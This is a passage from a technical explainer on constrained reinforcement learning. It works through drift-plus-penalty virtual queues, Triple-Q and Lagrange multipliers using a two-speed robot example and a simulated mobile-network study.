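To choose the starting value, the designer needs a rough idea of where the queue will settle, which depends on how often the way is cluttered. Guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. If the queue starts at 12 with V = 1, it takes about 1,000 steps to fall to 6, and during that time the robot goes fast only when the way is clear. It takes about four unsafe actions over those steps, within its budget of ten, but earns about 36 units less reward than the 30% policy.

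### How long the averages take to settle

Neely measures convergence time as the number of steps after which the average reward and average cost both stay close to their targets. For a desired accuracy η, he proves that with V = 1/η and an empty starting queue, both averages are within order η of their targets after 1/η² or more steps.

Earlier proofs of this result assumed slack. Neely's needs only a Lagrange multiplier, a price μ per unit of cost at which no policy improves on the benchmark once it pays for its risk:

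expected lost reward + μ × expected cost ≥ ℓ* + με for every policy.

For the robot μ = 6, the reward it gains per expected unsafe action on cluttered steps. A later section looks at the queue as a price of this kind. Neely's bound on the average expected cost after T steps is

ε + [Vμ + √(V²μ² + 2BT)]/T.

A multiplier exists whenever there is slack, but it can also exist without slack. If the robot's budget were zero, no policy could average below it, but a multiplier of 120 would still satisfy the condition. The queue would rise by 1 with every unsafe action and never fall. At V = 1 the robot would go fast in clutter until its sixth unsafe action and on clear steps until its 120th, then go slow forever. Its average number of unsafe actions per step would tend to zero, as required. Slack is also impossible when an average has to equal an exact target, since the average would have to be both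 below the target and above it.

A bound of order η can have large constants. With η = 0.01, the robot uses V = 100 and the theorem applies from step 10,000. At that step, Neely's formula allows the average cost to exceed the budget by 0.12, which is twelve times the budget. The robot is still in its initial rise, with an average cost of 0.024. A designer with a small budget therefore has to put actual numbers into the formula, and can set V and the length of the run separately instead of tying both to η.

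Under some conditions, the averages settle faster. Neely (2014), in *Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs*, studies how to send data over a single wireless link with as little power as possible. He first shows that no controller can converge in fewer than order 1/η steps if it isn't given the probabilities in advance. In his example, one packet arrives at each step, and the controller must decide at step 0 whether to transmit when the channel can carry two packets. It has no information yet about whether two is the most or the least this channel can carry. Whichever option it favors will be wrong for some channel. Even if it were given all the probabilities immediately afterwards, it would need order 1/η steps to average out that mistake.

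Neely proves that drift-plus-penalty control on this link comes close to the limit, with a convergence time of order log(1/η)/η and an average queue of order log(1/η). The proof relies on the link having only one queue and a finite number of channel states, so that the minimum power rises with the data rate in straight segments. The robot's trade-off has the same shape. Its best reward rises by 120 per expected unsafe action up to a rate of 0.004, and by 6 after that. With this shape, a small V is enough because the probability that the queue falls from 6V to zero shrinks exponentially as V grows, and the reward gap shrinks with it.

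If the robot could choose any speed and its risk rose smoothly with speed, the curve would have no straight segments. For wireless links with a smooth curve of this kind, Neely cites a proof by Berry and Gallager that staying within η of the minimum power requires an average backlog of at least order √(1/η). This holds even if the controller is given every probability.

### From expected averages to single runs

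The guarantees so far bound the expected values of reward and average queue. Neely's 2010 paper extends them to actual averages, with probability 1, under three conditions. The drift inequality with slack must hold after every possible history. The penalty, here the lost reward, must have bounded second moments and an expected value that never drops below some fixed number. The fourth power of the queue's next change must have a bounded expected value given the current queue. The robot meets all three conditions because its queue never changes by more than 0.99 in a step and its lost reward is either 0 or 0.6.

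The moment conditions exclude rare but enormous costs. Neely gives a counterexample in the 2012 journal version, with a queue that can shrink by at most 1 per step. At step t, a batch of 10√(t + 1) units arrives with probability 1/(100(t + 1)), and otherwise nothing arrives. The long-run expected average of the queue is at most 10/9. But on almost every run, the actual average keeps returning to values near 8 or above, because rare, huge batches keep arriving.

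The constraint holds with probability 1 even without slack, as long as the drift and the expected squared change in the queue are bounded. Neely's single-run proof for the reward does need slack when the Lyapunov function is the squared queue. He removes this requirement by replacing the square with a power between 1 and 2, but this can make the early excess much larger. With a power of 1.5, the robot would multiply expected cost by √Z(t) instead of Z(t), and would go fast in clutter until its queue reached 36V² instead of 6V. That is 36 instead of 6 at V = 1, and 360,000 instead of 600 at V = 100.

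These statements describe the limit and don't bound how long a single run takes to get close to it. Wei, Yu and Neely (2015), in *A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm*, bound this time for independent, identically distributed conditions with bounded rewards and costs and positive slack. With V = 1/η and a single constraint, the actual average reward and cost are both within order η of their targets after (1/η²) × log²(1/p) steps, with probability at least 1 − 2p. With several constraints, the time is (1/η²) times the larger of log²(1/η) × log(2/p) and log³(2/p).

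In their proof, Wei and colleagues track the running total of V × (lost reward − ℓ*) + Z(t) × (cost − ε). Under the drift-plus-penalty rule, the expected change in this total is never positive. A standard inequality shows that such a total is unlikely to climb far if no single step can change it by much. Here the change in a step can be as large as the queue, which in general has no upper limit. So they stop the total as soon as the queue passes a chosen level, apply the inequality to the stopped version, and show that the queue is unlikely to get that far. This last part needs slack because, above a certain level, the queue falls by at least half the slack per step on average, which makes very large queues exponentially unlikely. With a single constraint, they can cap the queue's value inside the total instead of stopping the total, which gives the shorter time.

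Under this result, raising confidence by reducing p from 1% to one in a million multiplies the required time for a single constraint by only nine. But the constants are large when slack is small. Always going slow gives the robot a slack of 0.01. With that slack and V = 1, the formula of Wei and colleagues guarantees that the queue tends downwards only once it is above about 340. The robot's queue in fact tends downwards as soon as it passes 6.

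## Learning the rewards, costs and dynamics while obeying the constraint

So far the robot has known how likely each speed is to be unsafe, and its speed has had no effect on what it meets next. A learning agent usually has to estimate the risks from its own accidents, and its actions usually change later states. When they do, choosing the best action one step at a time can make the queue grow forever.

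### Estimating risk from past steps

Suppose the robot estimates each unknown risk as the fraction of its fast steps in that situation that were unsafe. As the last section showed, an error in this estimate only shifts the queue level at which the robot slows down, which is 0.6V divided by the estimated risk. Since going fast adds the same reward in both situations, the robot mainly has to learn that clear steps are less risky than cluttered ones.

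This is fortunate because rare risks take a long time to measure. To reduce the standard error for clear steps to 0.001, the robot would have to go fast on about 5,000 of them, taking about 25 unsafe actions.

A robot that underestimates a risk soon corrects its estimate, because if it believes clutter is harmless, it goes fast there and has an accident. An overestimate can last, because the robot avoids the action and collects no more evidence about it. Suppose V = 10 and the queue starts at its long-run level of 60. The robot knows the risk in clutter but has only five trial runs on clear steps. One of the five ended in an unsafe action, which had about a 2.5% chance of happening. The robot therefore estimates the risk at 0.2 and goes slow on clear steps whenever the queue is above 30. The queue stays near 60 because the robot now uses its whole budget in clutter, where it goes fast half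 the time. It keeps to the budget but earns 0.46 per step instead of 0.916, and it almost never has a chance to discover its mistake.

If the queue had started empty, the robot would have gone fast everywhere at first and corrected its estimate, but it would also have had the early excess of unsafe actions. The controller in Neely's 2009 paper on max-weight learning instead explores on purpose. At each step, with a small probability, it ignores the queues and picks one of its options at random. If the robot did this on 1% of steps, it would get a fast run on a clear step about every 250 steps. Six safe runs would lower its estimate to 1/11 and raise the threshold to 66, so after about 1,500 steps it would start going fast on clear steps again. The exploration causes about 0.00012 unsafe actions per step, a little over 1% of the budget, and these also add to the queue. But the robot no longer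 always goes slow above a certain queue level, so the queue loses the fixed ceiling that held on every run.

Neely's paper is mainly about controllers that must make a first decision before observing the conditions. A wireless transmitter, for example, may have to choose between measuring its channels and transmitting blindly. Measuring is worthwhile only if the results are likely to change its next action, which depends on unknown probabilities. Three correlated channels with 1,024 possible states each would require estimating more than a billion probabilities. Neely's controller needs only one number for each first-stage option, the expected drift-plus-penalty sum after it observes the conditions and makes the best second decision. It estimates this number by averaging over earlier outcomes.

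Suppose that looking ahead reduces the robot's reward by 0.05, and that it can also choose its speed without looking. At a queue of 12V, going fast without looking has a sum of 0.024 × 12V = 0.288V. If the robot looks, it goes fast when the way is clear, with a sum of 0.06V, and slow when the way is cluttered, with a sum of 0.6V. If the way was clear in eight of its last ten looks, these sums average 0.168V. Adding 0.05V for the look gives 0.218V, which is less than 0.288V, so the robot should look. When the queue changes, it can recompute the average from the same ten looks.

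Neely notes that the best policy under a constraint is typically a mixture of options, such as going fast on 30% of cluttered steps, so simpler learning methods that try to identify a single best option and repeat it usually aren't enough. His algorithm can come as close to the optimum as desired, but getting closer takes longer to converge and increases delays.

### When an action leads somewhere dangerous

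Max-weight learning still assumes that today's decision doesn't affect tomorrow's conditions. That assumption fails when the robot has to choose between two routes at a junction. Both routes are safe in themselves. The shortcut earns a reward of 1 but leads into a crowd, while the long way earns 0.4 and leads to another junction. In the crowd the robot has no choice. It earns 1, takes an unsafe action with probability 0.10, and comes out at the next junction.

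The drift-plus-penalty rule evaluates actions only one step ahead. Over that step, the shortcut loses no reward and has no expected cost, so its sum is zero, compared with 0.6V for the long way. The rule therefore selects the shortcut no matter how high the queue is. The robot then spends every other step in the crowd, with an unsafe rate of 0.05, and its queue rises by 0.04 per step forever. This violates the long-run constraint itself, which the robot could easily have met by always taking the long way.

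When the robot decides whether to take the shortcut, it should count the unsafe actions expected in the crowd that follows. The shortcut step and the crowd step together lose no reward and add 0.10 expected unsafe actions, while two steps on the long way lose 1.2 in reward and add none. The robot should therefore take the shortcut while the queue is below 12V. The queue then settles around 12V, and the robot takes the shortcut at one junction in nine. This puts it in the crowd on a tenth of its steps and makes its unsafe rate exactly 0.01.

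### Choosing how often to visit each state

To account for later states, the agent can choose the fraction of time it spends in each state taking each action. Average reward and average cost are then weighted sums of these visit frequencies. The frequencies must satisfy flow balance, which means that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. For the robot, the fraction of time spent in the crowd must equal the fraction of steps on which it takes the shortcut.

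*Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2017) applies the idea to several systems that run in parallel and share one or more constraints. Its example is a data center that must serve all arriving jobs at the lowest electricity cost, using servers that can be active, idle or starting up. A fleet of robots with a common safety budget would have the same structure.

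At each step, every system weights the most recent rewards by V and the most recent costs by the queues, as in drift-plus-penalty control. It shifts its visit frequencies towards the state-action pairs with the lowest weighted sums, with a penalty for moving far from the previous frequencies. It maintains flow balance by projection, taking the nearest set of frequencies that satisfies it. It then converts the frequencies into a probability for each action in its current state. The queues track only the shared constraints, and the projection requires known transition probabilities.

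The penalty for large policy changes matters because a system needs time to reach the visit frequencies of a new policy. Wei and colleagues first analyze an imaginary system that reaches them immediately. Because the policy changes slowly, the real system's visit frequencies stay close to those of the imaginary one, and they can bound the difference. They also have to assume that the effect of the starting state fades under any sequence of policies. The junction example violates this assumption, since a robot that always takes the long way never reaches the crowd. The assumption would hold if every policy included a small chance of random movement between all the states.

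The algorithm's regret is the total reward it loses against the best fixed policy that meets the constraint, and its violation is its total cost above the budget. Both are at most of order √T over T steps. The rewards may change arbitrarily as long as the changes don't depend on the agent's actions, but the costs must be drawn independently from the same distribution at each step. √T is the best possible order for regret, even in simpler problems without states or constraints.

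Two bounds of the same order can differ greatly in size. For the two-speed robot, setting V = √T in drift-plus-penalty control gives regret of at most 0.012√T and a violation of about 6√T, once the run is long enough for the queue to level off. Over a million steps, that is at most 12 units of lost reward, but about 6,000 unsafe actions beyond the budget of 10,000.

*Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots* (Neely, 2024) uses queues to enforce flow balance as well. In its example, a robot moves around a grid of 20 cells, where objects of varying value appear and disappear. The robot must bring each object home before picking up another. It has 40 basic states, defined by its position and whether it is carrying an object. It observes the value of every object currently on the grid, but the distribution of those values is unknown.

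The algorithm runs a virtual robot alongside the real one. At each step it

1. chooses how to divide the virtual robot's time among the 40 states, before looking at the current objects;
2. looks at the objects and chooses an action for every state, in case the robot is there;
3. updates the queues from the virtual robot's time and actions;
4. has the real robot carry out the action chosen for the state it is actually in.

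If the first step depended on the current objects, the virtual robot could jump to wherever a valuable one had just appeared, which the real robot can't do.

Each state has a signed flow queue that rises with the virtual time spent there and falls when virtual actions lead into it. In the junction example, a high safety queue heavily penalizes time in the crowd, so the virtual robot spends little time there. If its actions at junctions keep leading into the crowd, the crowd's flow queue becomes negative, and the rule for choosing actions then adds a penalty to the shortcut. The danger of the crowd therefore affects the earlier choice at the junction without explicit planning.

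Neely proves that the virtual robot's averages come within order η of their targets after order 1/η² steps, however many combinations of objects are possible. For the real robot, he offers a conjecture and simulations. Over a million simulated steps, including the time spent learning, the real robot earned 0.660 per step. The best hand-designed rule in Neely's comparison, which he tuned using the true distribution, earns 0.668. The result depended heavily on α, which controls how slowly the virtual robot's time allocation changes. The real robot earned 0.642 at α = 50 but only 0.007 at α = 25.

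In another test, Neely raised the value of objects in a cell near home. The virtual robot learned to stay within four cells on one side of the grid. The real robot strayed into the far corner and stayed there for about 99% of the run, because the virtual robot had spent so little time there that its instruction for that corner was still to stay put. Neely fixed this with a rule that sends the real robot home if it spends much of its time in a state that the virtual robot almost never visits.

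This failure reduced only the reward, but a similar one could break a safety constraint, because the cost queues also track the virtual robot and not the real one. A real robot stuck in a hazardous cell could exceed its budget while its safety queue stayed small, since the summed inequality limits only the costs that enter the queue. In the one test with a constraint, average power was limited to 0.9 and the real robot used 0.886, with the rule for sending it home switched on.

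### Aiming below the budget

A violation of order √T means that the total overspend may keep growing, even though the average overspend goes to zero. A designer can prevent this by giving the agent a slightly smaller budget, ε − s. If Z(t) now counts cost above ε − s and starts at zero, summing its updates gives

total cost over T steps ≤ εT + Z(T) − sT.

The saved margin sT grows steadily, and once it exceeds the queue, the agent is back within its original budget. With V = 1 the robot's queue settles near 6, so a margin of s = 0.002 repays the early excess after about 6/0.002 = 3,000 steps. From then on the robot goes fast on 20% of cluttered steps instead of 30%, which costs it 0.012 in reward per step. Other margins give:

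| Margin s | Steps until the excess is repaid | Long-run reward lost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,000 | 0.006 |
| 0.002 | 3,000 | 0.012 |
| 0.005 | 1,200 | 0.030 |
| 0.008 | 900 | 0.276 |

The robot loses so much reward in the last row because a margin above 0.006 forces it to slow down on clear steps as well, where each expected unsafe action yields 120 units of reward instead of 6. Once the robot has offset its early excess of unsafe actions, it can drop the margin and use the full budget. By then it has lost roughly the reward it gained from that excess.

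A margin s has to be smaller than the slack, but unlike a head start for the queue, it doesn't require a guess at where the queue will settle. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound the reward lost to the margin by mixing two policies. (This is Honghao Wei; the 2017 paper is by Xiaohan Wei.) The mixture uses a policy with slack δ a fraction s/δ of the time, and the best policy within the full budget the rest of the time. This meets the budget reduced by s, so the lost reward is at most s/δ times the largest possible reward.

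For the robot, mixing in a policy of always going slow with a weight of 20% gives a margin of 0.002, since that policy has a slack of 0.01, but loses 0.103 per step. Mixing in a policy of going fast only on clear steps, which has a slack of 0.006, with a weight of one third gives the same margin and loses only 0.012 per step. The general bound has to cover the worse case.

The same arithmetic applies when the violation is of order √T. A margin of order 1/√T lowers the total violation by order √T, enough to cancel it if the constant is large enough, and adds regret of only order √T. The margin must fit within the slack, which can require an extremely long run.

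### Triple-Q

Methods based on visit frequencies require a model of how actions change the state. Triple-Q, the algorithm in the 2021 paper, learns without being given such a model or building one. The agent acts in K episodes of H steps each, and the constraint limits the expected cost per episode. Wei and colleagues express this limit as a minimum on a "utility", which for a safety cost is the number of safe steps.

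The name refers to two tables and a queue. For each state, action and step of the episode, one table estimates the reward from there to the end of the episode. The other estimates the number of safe steps over the same period. In the agent's current state, it takes the action with the largest value of

V × (estimated reward to the end) + Z × (estimated safe steps to the end).

This rule makes the drift-plus-penalty comparison over whole futures instead of single steps. At the junction, the tables would eventually show that the shortcut brings 1.2 more reward and 0.1 fewer safe steps than two steps on the long way. The agent would then correctly take the shortcut while Z is below 12V. The paper writes the rule using Z/V as an estimate of the Lagrange multiplier and sets V to K^0.2.

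After each step, the agent updates the entry for the state and action it just used in both the reward table and the safety table. The new entry is a weighted average of the old one and a new sample. The sample combines the observed reward or safety value, the table's value for the next state and action, and a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. Both tables use the action the agent actually takes next. If each used its own best next action instead, the reward table would evaluate an agent that ignores safety and the safety table one that ignores reward, so neither would describe the agent's actual behavior.

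The new sample gets a weight of (K^0.2 + 1)/(K^0.2 + t) on the t-th visit, where K is the number of episodes. With 20,000 episodes, the weight is still almost one half on the tenth visit, compared with one tenth in a plain average. Older samples therefore lose influence quickly, which helps because they relied on poorer estimates of what comes later.

The bonuses keep the agent from avoiding an action forever after one unlucky trial. But they go into both tables, and every entry starts at the highest possible value, so an untried action looks both rewarding and safe, and the agent learns which actions are dangerous by taking them.

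The queue changes only once per frame, a block of K^0.6 episodes. With 20,000 episodes there are about 53 frames of about 380 episodes each. If the queue changed more often, the agent would have too little time to learn good behavior for one value of Z before the next arrived. If it changed less often, Z would take too long to reach a useful level. At the end of each frame the algorithm computes

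Z ← max(Z + estimated cost per episode − (budget per episode − s), 0),

resets the visit counts, and adds a further bonus to the reward table so that its estimates stay optimistic under the new Z.

The estimated cost comes from the safety table, not from a count of unsafe actions. Because that table is optimistic, the queue can leave out some of the real cost. The margin s has to cover this error as well as the early excess.

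Wei and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order K^0.8, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from balancing several terms. Errors in the tables add up to order K^0.8 over the run. The queue is of order K^0.2, and each unit in it represents one unit of cost in each of a frame's K^0.6 episodes, which also gives K^0.8. A margin of order K^−0.2 lowers the total cost over K episodes by order K^0.8, with a constant large enough to offset both of these amounts. The margin also reduces the total reward by the same order. Algorithms that estimate the transition probabilities had already achieved order √K for both regret and violation. At a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^0.8 is about 63,000. Whether a model-free algorithm could do better was an open question in 2021.

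If K is large enough, the total violation is zero, both in expectation and with high probability. This total is summed over all episodes, so later caution may offset early excess. The high-probability result applies to the expected costs of the policies the agent used, so the actual number of unsafe actions can still be higher by chance.

"Large enough" means

K ≥ (16√(SAH⁶ι³)/δ)⁵, with ι = 128 log(√(2SAH) × K),

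where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the slack per episode. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps per episode and a slack of 0.5, this comes to about 6 × 10⁵² episodes. A computer that had simulated a trillion episodes per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁹.

The condition ensures that the margin is at most half the slack. At 20,000 episodes, the paper's formula would set s to about 40 million in this problem, where an episode can contain at most five unsafe actions. Even at the smallest K the theorem covers, its regret bound allows a loss of 13/16 of the largest possible reward in every episode, regardless of the number of states or the slack.

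The theorem therefore proves that a model-free agent can eventually offset all of its early violations while its average regret goes to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover runs of any practical length. The algorithm may still work in fewer than 10⁵² episodes, because the proof combines worst-case bounds at every stage and raises the result to the fifth power.

Triple-Q did far better in the paper's experiments than the bound guarantees. In a grid world where the agent could hit obstacles at most six times per episode on average, it learned a good policy within the limit in about 20,000 episodes, averaged over five trials. A version with neural networks in place of tables learned to steer towards a goal around hazardous areas, with an expected cost limit of 15 per episode. It needed about 0.45 million training steps, against 4.5 million for WCSAC, an earlier safe reinforcement learning algorithm.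 These results suggest that the method works in small simulations with fairly generous cost limits. They don't test the zero-violation theorem, because the runs were far too short for it to apply and a margin set by the paper's formula would have far outweighed the reward.

Triple-Q also doesn't specify which policy to use once learning ends. In theory, the agent can store every policy it has used and pick one at random for each new episode, which reproduces the average reward and cost of the whole training run. Some of the stored policies may be well over the budget, since the method doesn't require each one to be safe. Wei and colleagues suggest the more practical alternative of freezing the two tables and continuing to update the queue. In the grid world, this performed about as well as continued learning.

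## Virtual queues compared with Lagrange multipliers in trained policies

Triple-Q treats Z/V as an estimate of the Lagrange multiplier, and the two-speed robot's rule can be read the same way. Dividing its drift-plus-penalty sum by V doesn't change which action comes out lowest, so the robot could equally minimize

lost reward + (Z(t)/V) × expected cost.

Z(t)/V is therefore a penalty, in units of reward per unsafe action. The robot's queue settles near 6V, so the penalty settles near 6, which is also the value of the Lagrange multiplier.

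To see why the two agree, suppose the robot pays a fixed price λ for each unit of cost above its budget and earns λ for each unit below it. The lowest expected total it can reach per step is

q(λ) = the minimum over policies of [expected lost reward + λ × (expected cost − ε)].

When the multiplier λ is below 6, the robot does best by going fast everywhere, and q(λ) = 0.014λ. Between 6 and 120, it does best by going fast only on clear steps, and q(λ) = 0.12 − 0.006λ. The function q, known as the dual function, therefore peaks at λ = 6, where its value is 0.084, the same as the reward that the 30% policy loses. Its slopes before and after the peak, 0.014 and −0.006, equal the queue's average change per step in each range. Each queue update therefore moves λ uphill on average, by 1/V times the slope. Neely's 2014 analysis of convergence time notes that drift-plus-penalty control without randomness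 closely resembles the subgradient method, a standard way of maximizing the dual function, with a step size of 1/V.

How closely the queue stays to V times the multiplier depends on the shape of the peak. Huang and Neely show that with a sharp peak like the robot's, the queue is mostly within a distance of order log V. With a rounded peak, the pull weakens near the top, and the distance grows to order √V × log V. In both cases, dividing the queue by V gives an estimate of the multiplier whose error shrinks as V grows. Their result for sharp peaks also covers conditions that follow a Markov chain, so with a large V, the robot's estimate would still settle around 6 if clutter came in long stretches.

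The actions never settle, because going fast and going slow in clutter are equally good when the penalty weight is exactly 6. Small movements of the weight around 6 produce the 30% mixture, so how often the weight changes matters.

### Changing the price after each episode or at every step

Lagrangian methods for trained policies commonly keep the price fixed for a whole training episode and then compute

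price ← max(price + step size × (average cost in the episode − ε), 0).

Suppose the robot trains in episodes of 1,000 steps with a step size of 100, and always learns the best policy for the current multiplier. The multiplier rises by about 1.4 after an episode in which the robot goes fast everywhere, and falls by about 0.6 after one in which it goes fast only on clear steps. Once the multiplier has climbed to 6, the robot goes fast everywhere in three episodes out of ten, with about 24 unsafe actions in each, and has about four in each of the other seven. The average is ten, as the budget requires, but no single episode is close to that average.

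A virtual queue changes the penalty on unsafe actions within the episode, so the robot can mix both behaviors in one run. But if the queue restarts at zero each episode, the early excess of unsafe actions repeats. With V = 1, every episode then has about 16 unsafe actions. The summed inequality still holds within each episode, but resetting the queue erases the record of the excess that later caution should have offset.

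### Base stations and users with separate budgets

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) compares virtual queues with Lagrange multipliers in a simulated mobile network. Three base stations serve 20 moving users for 10,000 steps, and each station serves at most one user at a time. Each station may be on for at most 60% of the steps. Each user may change stations at most 149 times, because every change, or handover, interrupts service. These 23 limits interact, since a handover happens only if a user requests a new station and that station picks the user.

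The goal is to give every user a good data rate throughout the run. Jeong and colleagues divide the run into windows of 1,000 steps and sum the logarithms of each user's average rate in each window. A user who gets nothing for a whole window lowers this score sharply. With a single average over the whole run, a controller could use up its energy early and still score well. A simple benchmark that always used the strongest signal did this, leaving the network without any active station for 40% of the run. It scored about as well as several trained policies on the whole-run measure, but its windowed score was −70.9, far below all of them.

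All the trained methods share one architecture. One neural network chooses which station each user requests, and a second decides whether each station switches on and which of up to five candidates it serves. A third network evaluates the whole system during training. Afterwards, each user and station acts on its own observations. At every step, the agents receive a shared reward minus a penalty, at its current weight, for the energy and handovers they used.

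Because the windowed score depends on averages, it doesn't split into a reward for each step. Jeong and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- The logarithm of each user's current rate ignores past service and heavily penalizes every user not served at that moment.
- The current rate divided by the user's running average favors users who have received little so far. This average can cover the whole run or emphasize the current window.
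- The current rate multiplied by a fairness queue favors users in proportion to how far their service has fallen behind a target.

Each substitute ran once with multipliers and once with queues. The multipliers changed only between training episodes, and the agents using them also observed how much of each budget remained. The queues restarted at zero in every episode and changed at every step, and the agents using them observed the queues instead of the remaining budgets. The experiments therefore compare two complete methods that differ in more than when updates happen.

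### What each method guarantees

Jeong and colleagues prove that, with multipliers, the expected violation averaged over K training episodes is at most of order 1/√K. The total excess is at most the final multiplier divided by the step size, a bound similar to the queue's summed inequality. Slack in the constraint keeps the final multiplier bounded, because when the multiplier is large enough, the penalty for exceeding the constraint outweighs the reward gained.

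This proof assumes that training always comes within some fixed error of the best policy for the current multipliers, and it replaces the observed violations with their expected values. Even then, the result limits only the average violation over training. Some episodes may far exceed the budget, like the robot's episodes with 24 unsafe actions, and the bound doesn't restrict when violations occur within an episode.

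For queues, they bound the excess at every point within an episode. Measure energy in active steps, so that switching a station on for one step costs 1, and suppose that for every t

average over the first t steps of E[queue × (energy used − allowance per step)] ≤ D.

Then the drift bound gives

expected active steps in the first t ≤ 0.6t + √((2D + 1)t).

The excess is of order √t, while the allowance grows in proportion to t.

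For the two-speed robot, comparing the rule's choice with the 30% policy at each step proves that the condition holds with D = 0.084V. No such proof is available for a trained network, so Jeong and colleagues estimated D from its behavior. For queue policies retrained at run lengths from 2,000 to 20,000 steps, the estimates were between 16 and 39. For a controller that used queue-based weights but chose greedily at each step without learning, they rose from 96 to 623. Results from four run lengths can't establish that D stays bounded in longer runs. With D = 27.7, the estimate for one of the better policies at 10,000 steps, the bound allows about 530 active steps halfway through, on top of an allowance of 3,000.

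### Similar results after different amounts of training

These are the averages over five training runs, each tested on five further random seeds:

| Reward substitute | Price | Training episodes | Total data rate (Gbps) | Windowed score | Steps with no active station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of rate | Multiplier | 30 | 6.31 | −29.2 | 14% |
| Logarithm of rate | Queue | 10 | 6.51 | −50.7 | 27% |
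| Fairness queue | Multiplier | 70 | 5.92 | −26.9 | 5% |
| Fairness queue | Queue | 10 | 5.85 | −25.9 | 8% |
| Running average, whole run | Multiplier | 70 | 7.61 | −26.2 | 9% |
| Running average, whole run | Queue | 10 | 7.75 | −25.6 | 10% |
| Running average, windowed | Multiplier | 70 | 6.71 | −25.8 | 7% |
| Running average, windowed | Queue | 10 | 6.83 | −23.0 | 9% |

The choice of reward affected the data rate much more than the choice of price did. Switching from the fairness queue to the whole-run average added 1.7 to 1.9 Gbps with either price. With the reward held fixed, the largest difference in score outside the logarithmic design was 2.8, or roughly 15% in a typical user's rate, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

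Policies trained with queues did reach these scores with a seventh of the training that multipliers needed. A multiplier's value has to be adjusted over many episodes, and the energy multipliers took 25 to 30 episodes to settle near 40.

The logarithmic design is the exception. Its penalty for unserved users was so large that the virtual queue hardly restrained the stations, whereas the Lagrange multiplier could keep rising until it matched the scale of the reward.

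The two methods also used their budgets differently over time. Multiplier policies kept stations on for a nearly constant 53–54% of steps, leaving some energy unused. Queue policies began above the energy allowance, then used less as the weight on energy use rose. For handovers, at least with the fairness-queue reward, the multiplier policy instead exceeded its allowance for the first 8,000 steps, while the queue policy followed its allowance closely after about 1,000.

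### When the price rises too slowly

A virtual queue that starts at zero imposes no penalty at first, and in a short run the budget may be gone before the penalty is high enough to matter. Jeong and colleagues analyze a station that gains a fixed reward G from each active step. If the station may be active for a fraction η of the time, its queue, which sets the penalty, rises by 1 − η per active step. The station therefore stays active for G/(1 − η) steps before the penalty reaches G. If its total allowance is smaller than that, the station uses it up before the penalty can stop it.

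In the simulations, an active step uses 0.1 units of energy and the allowance is 0.06 per step, so the queue of a station that is always on rises by 0.04 per step. The queue takes about 1,000 steps to reach 40, the level at which the multipliers settled. That is about a sixth of the 6,000 active steps the station is allowed in a run of 10,000 steps, but most of the 1,200 it is allowed in a run of 2,000.

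Queue policies did worse in shorter runs. At 2,000 steps they left the network without an active station 16–19% of the time, compared with 3–5% for multiplier policies, which apply their learned penalty from the first step. When Jeong and colleagues instead cut the energy budget from 60% to 50% of steps, the figures were 17–23% for queues and 6–7% for multipliers.

Their remedy is to multiply the energy queue by a constant α before using it as a price. The price then reaches any given level α times sooner. In the robot's rule this would be the same as dividing V by α. The table gives the share of steps with no active station when they retrained the policy with the windowed running average:

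| Setting | α = 1 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9.0% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Energy budget of 50% | 17.2% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 2,000 steps | 16.4% | 10.5% | 8.3% | 5.4% |

In the default setting, raising α from 1 to 8 reduced the estimate of D from 27.7 to 1.6. This lowered the extra use allowed halfway through the run from about 530 active steps to 145. The scaled queue also scored 4.0 higher than the multiplier in this setting (p = 0.043). In the shortest runs, the multiplier still left fewer gaps in service, but with five training runs per method, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.081).

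At α = 16 the policy began to leave energy unused in the default setting, much as the robot wastes budget when V is too small. Jeong and colleagues recommend values of α from 4 to 8 only for the conditions they tested. Finding the right value takes extra training, but four attempts of ten episodes each total 40 episodes, still fewer than the 70 needed for a multiplier. Starting each queue near its long-run level would address the same delay without changing V, but the queues in these experiments always started at zero.

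### A mask that keeps the budget on every run

All of these results also rely on an action mask that is separate from the virtual queues and multipliers. During testing, the mask removes any action that would exceed the remaining budget, so no run can go over budget, whatever the networks output. A station without enough energy for another step has to switch off, and a user with no handovers left may request only the station that last served it. The robot in the first section had the same kind of safeguard when it went slow for the rest of the run after its tenth unsafe action.

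When Jeong and colleagues turned the mask off, at least 96% of runs exceeded a budget under every trained method. The violations may be less serious than this figure suggests, because a run counts if it exceeds any of its 23 budgets by any amount. If each budget were exceeded in only 13% of runs, independently of the others, 96% of runs would still exceed at least one. But the result shows that neither virtual queues nor Lagrange multipliers can replace a hard limit.

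With the mask, a station that uses its energy too quickly shuts down toward the end of the run and loses reward, which is why the table above counts steps with no active station. The penalty on energy use is still needed to spread the budget over the run. Jeong and colleagues leave the mask off during training so that the agents experience violations and learn from them.

A mask like this requires an upper bound on how much each action can count against the safety limit, and an alternative in every state that stays within that limit. The two-speed robot can always go slow, but the robot that chose between two routes has no such alternative once it is in the crowd. Its mask would have to block the shortcut one step earlier, which requires information about where the shortcut leads.

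### What a neural policy inherits from the theorems

The guarantees for drift-plus-penalty control hold if every action keeps the drift-plus-penalty expression within a fixed amount of its minimum. Training a network on a drift-plus-penalty reward doesn't ensure this, because the gap from the minimum after a wrong choice grows with the queue. If the robot goes fast in clutter when it should go slow, the gap is 0.1 × Z(t) − 0.6V, which grows without limit as Z(t) grows.

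Some mistakes of this kind are harmless. Suppose a network goes fast on 10% of cluttered steps no matter how high the queue is, and otherwise acts correctly. At queue levels between 6V and 120V, its unsafe rate is 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.006, so the queue still falls. If it goes fast on 40% of cluttered steps, the rate is 0.012 and the queue keeps rising. Whether the constraint holds therefore depends on how the network acts at high queue levels, which may have been rare in training.

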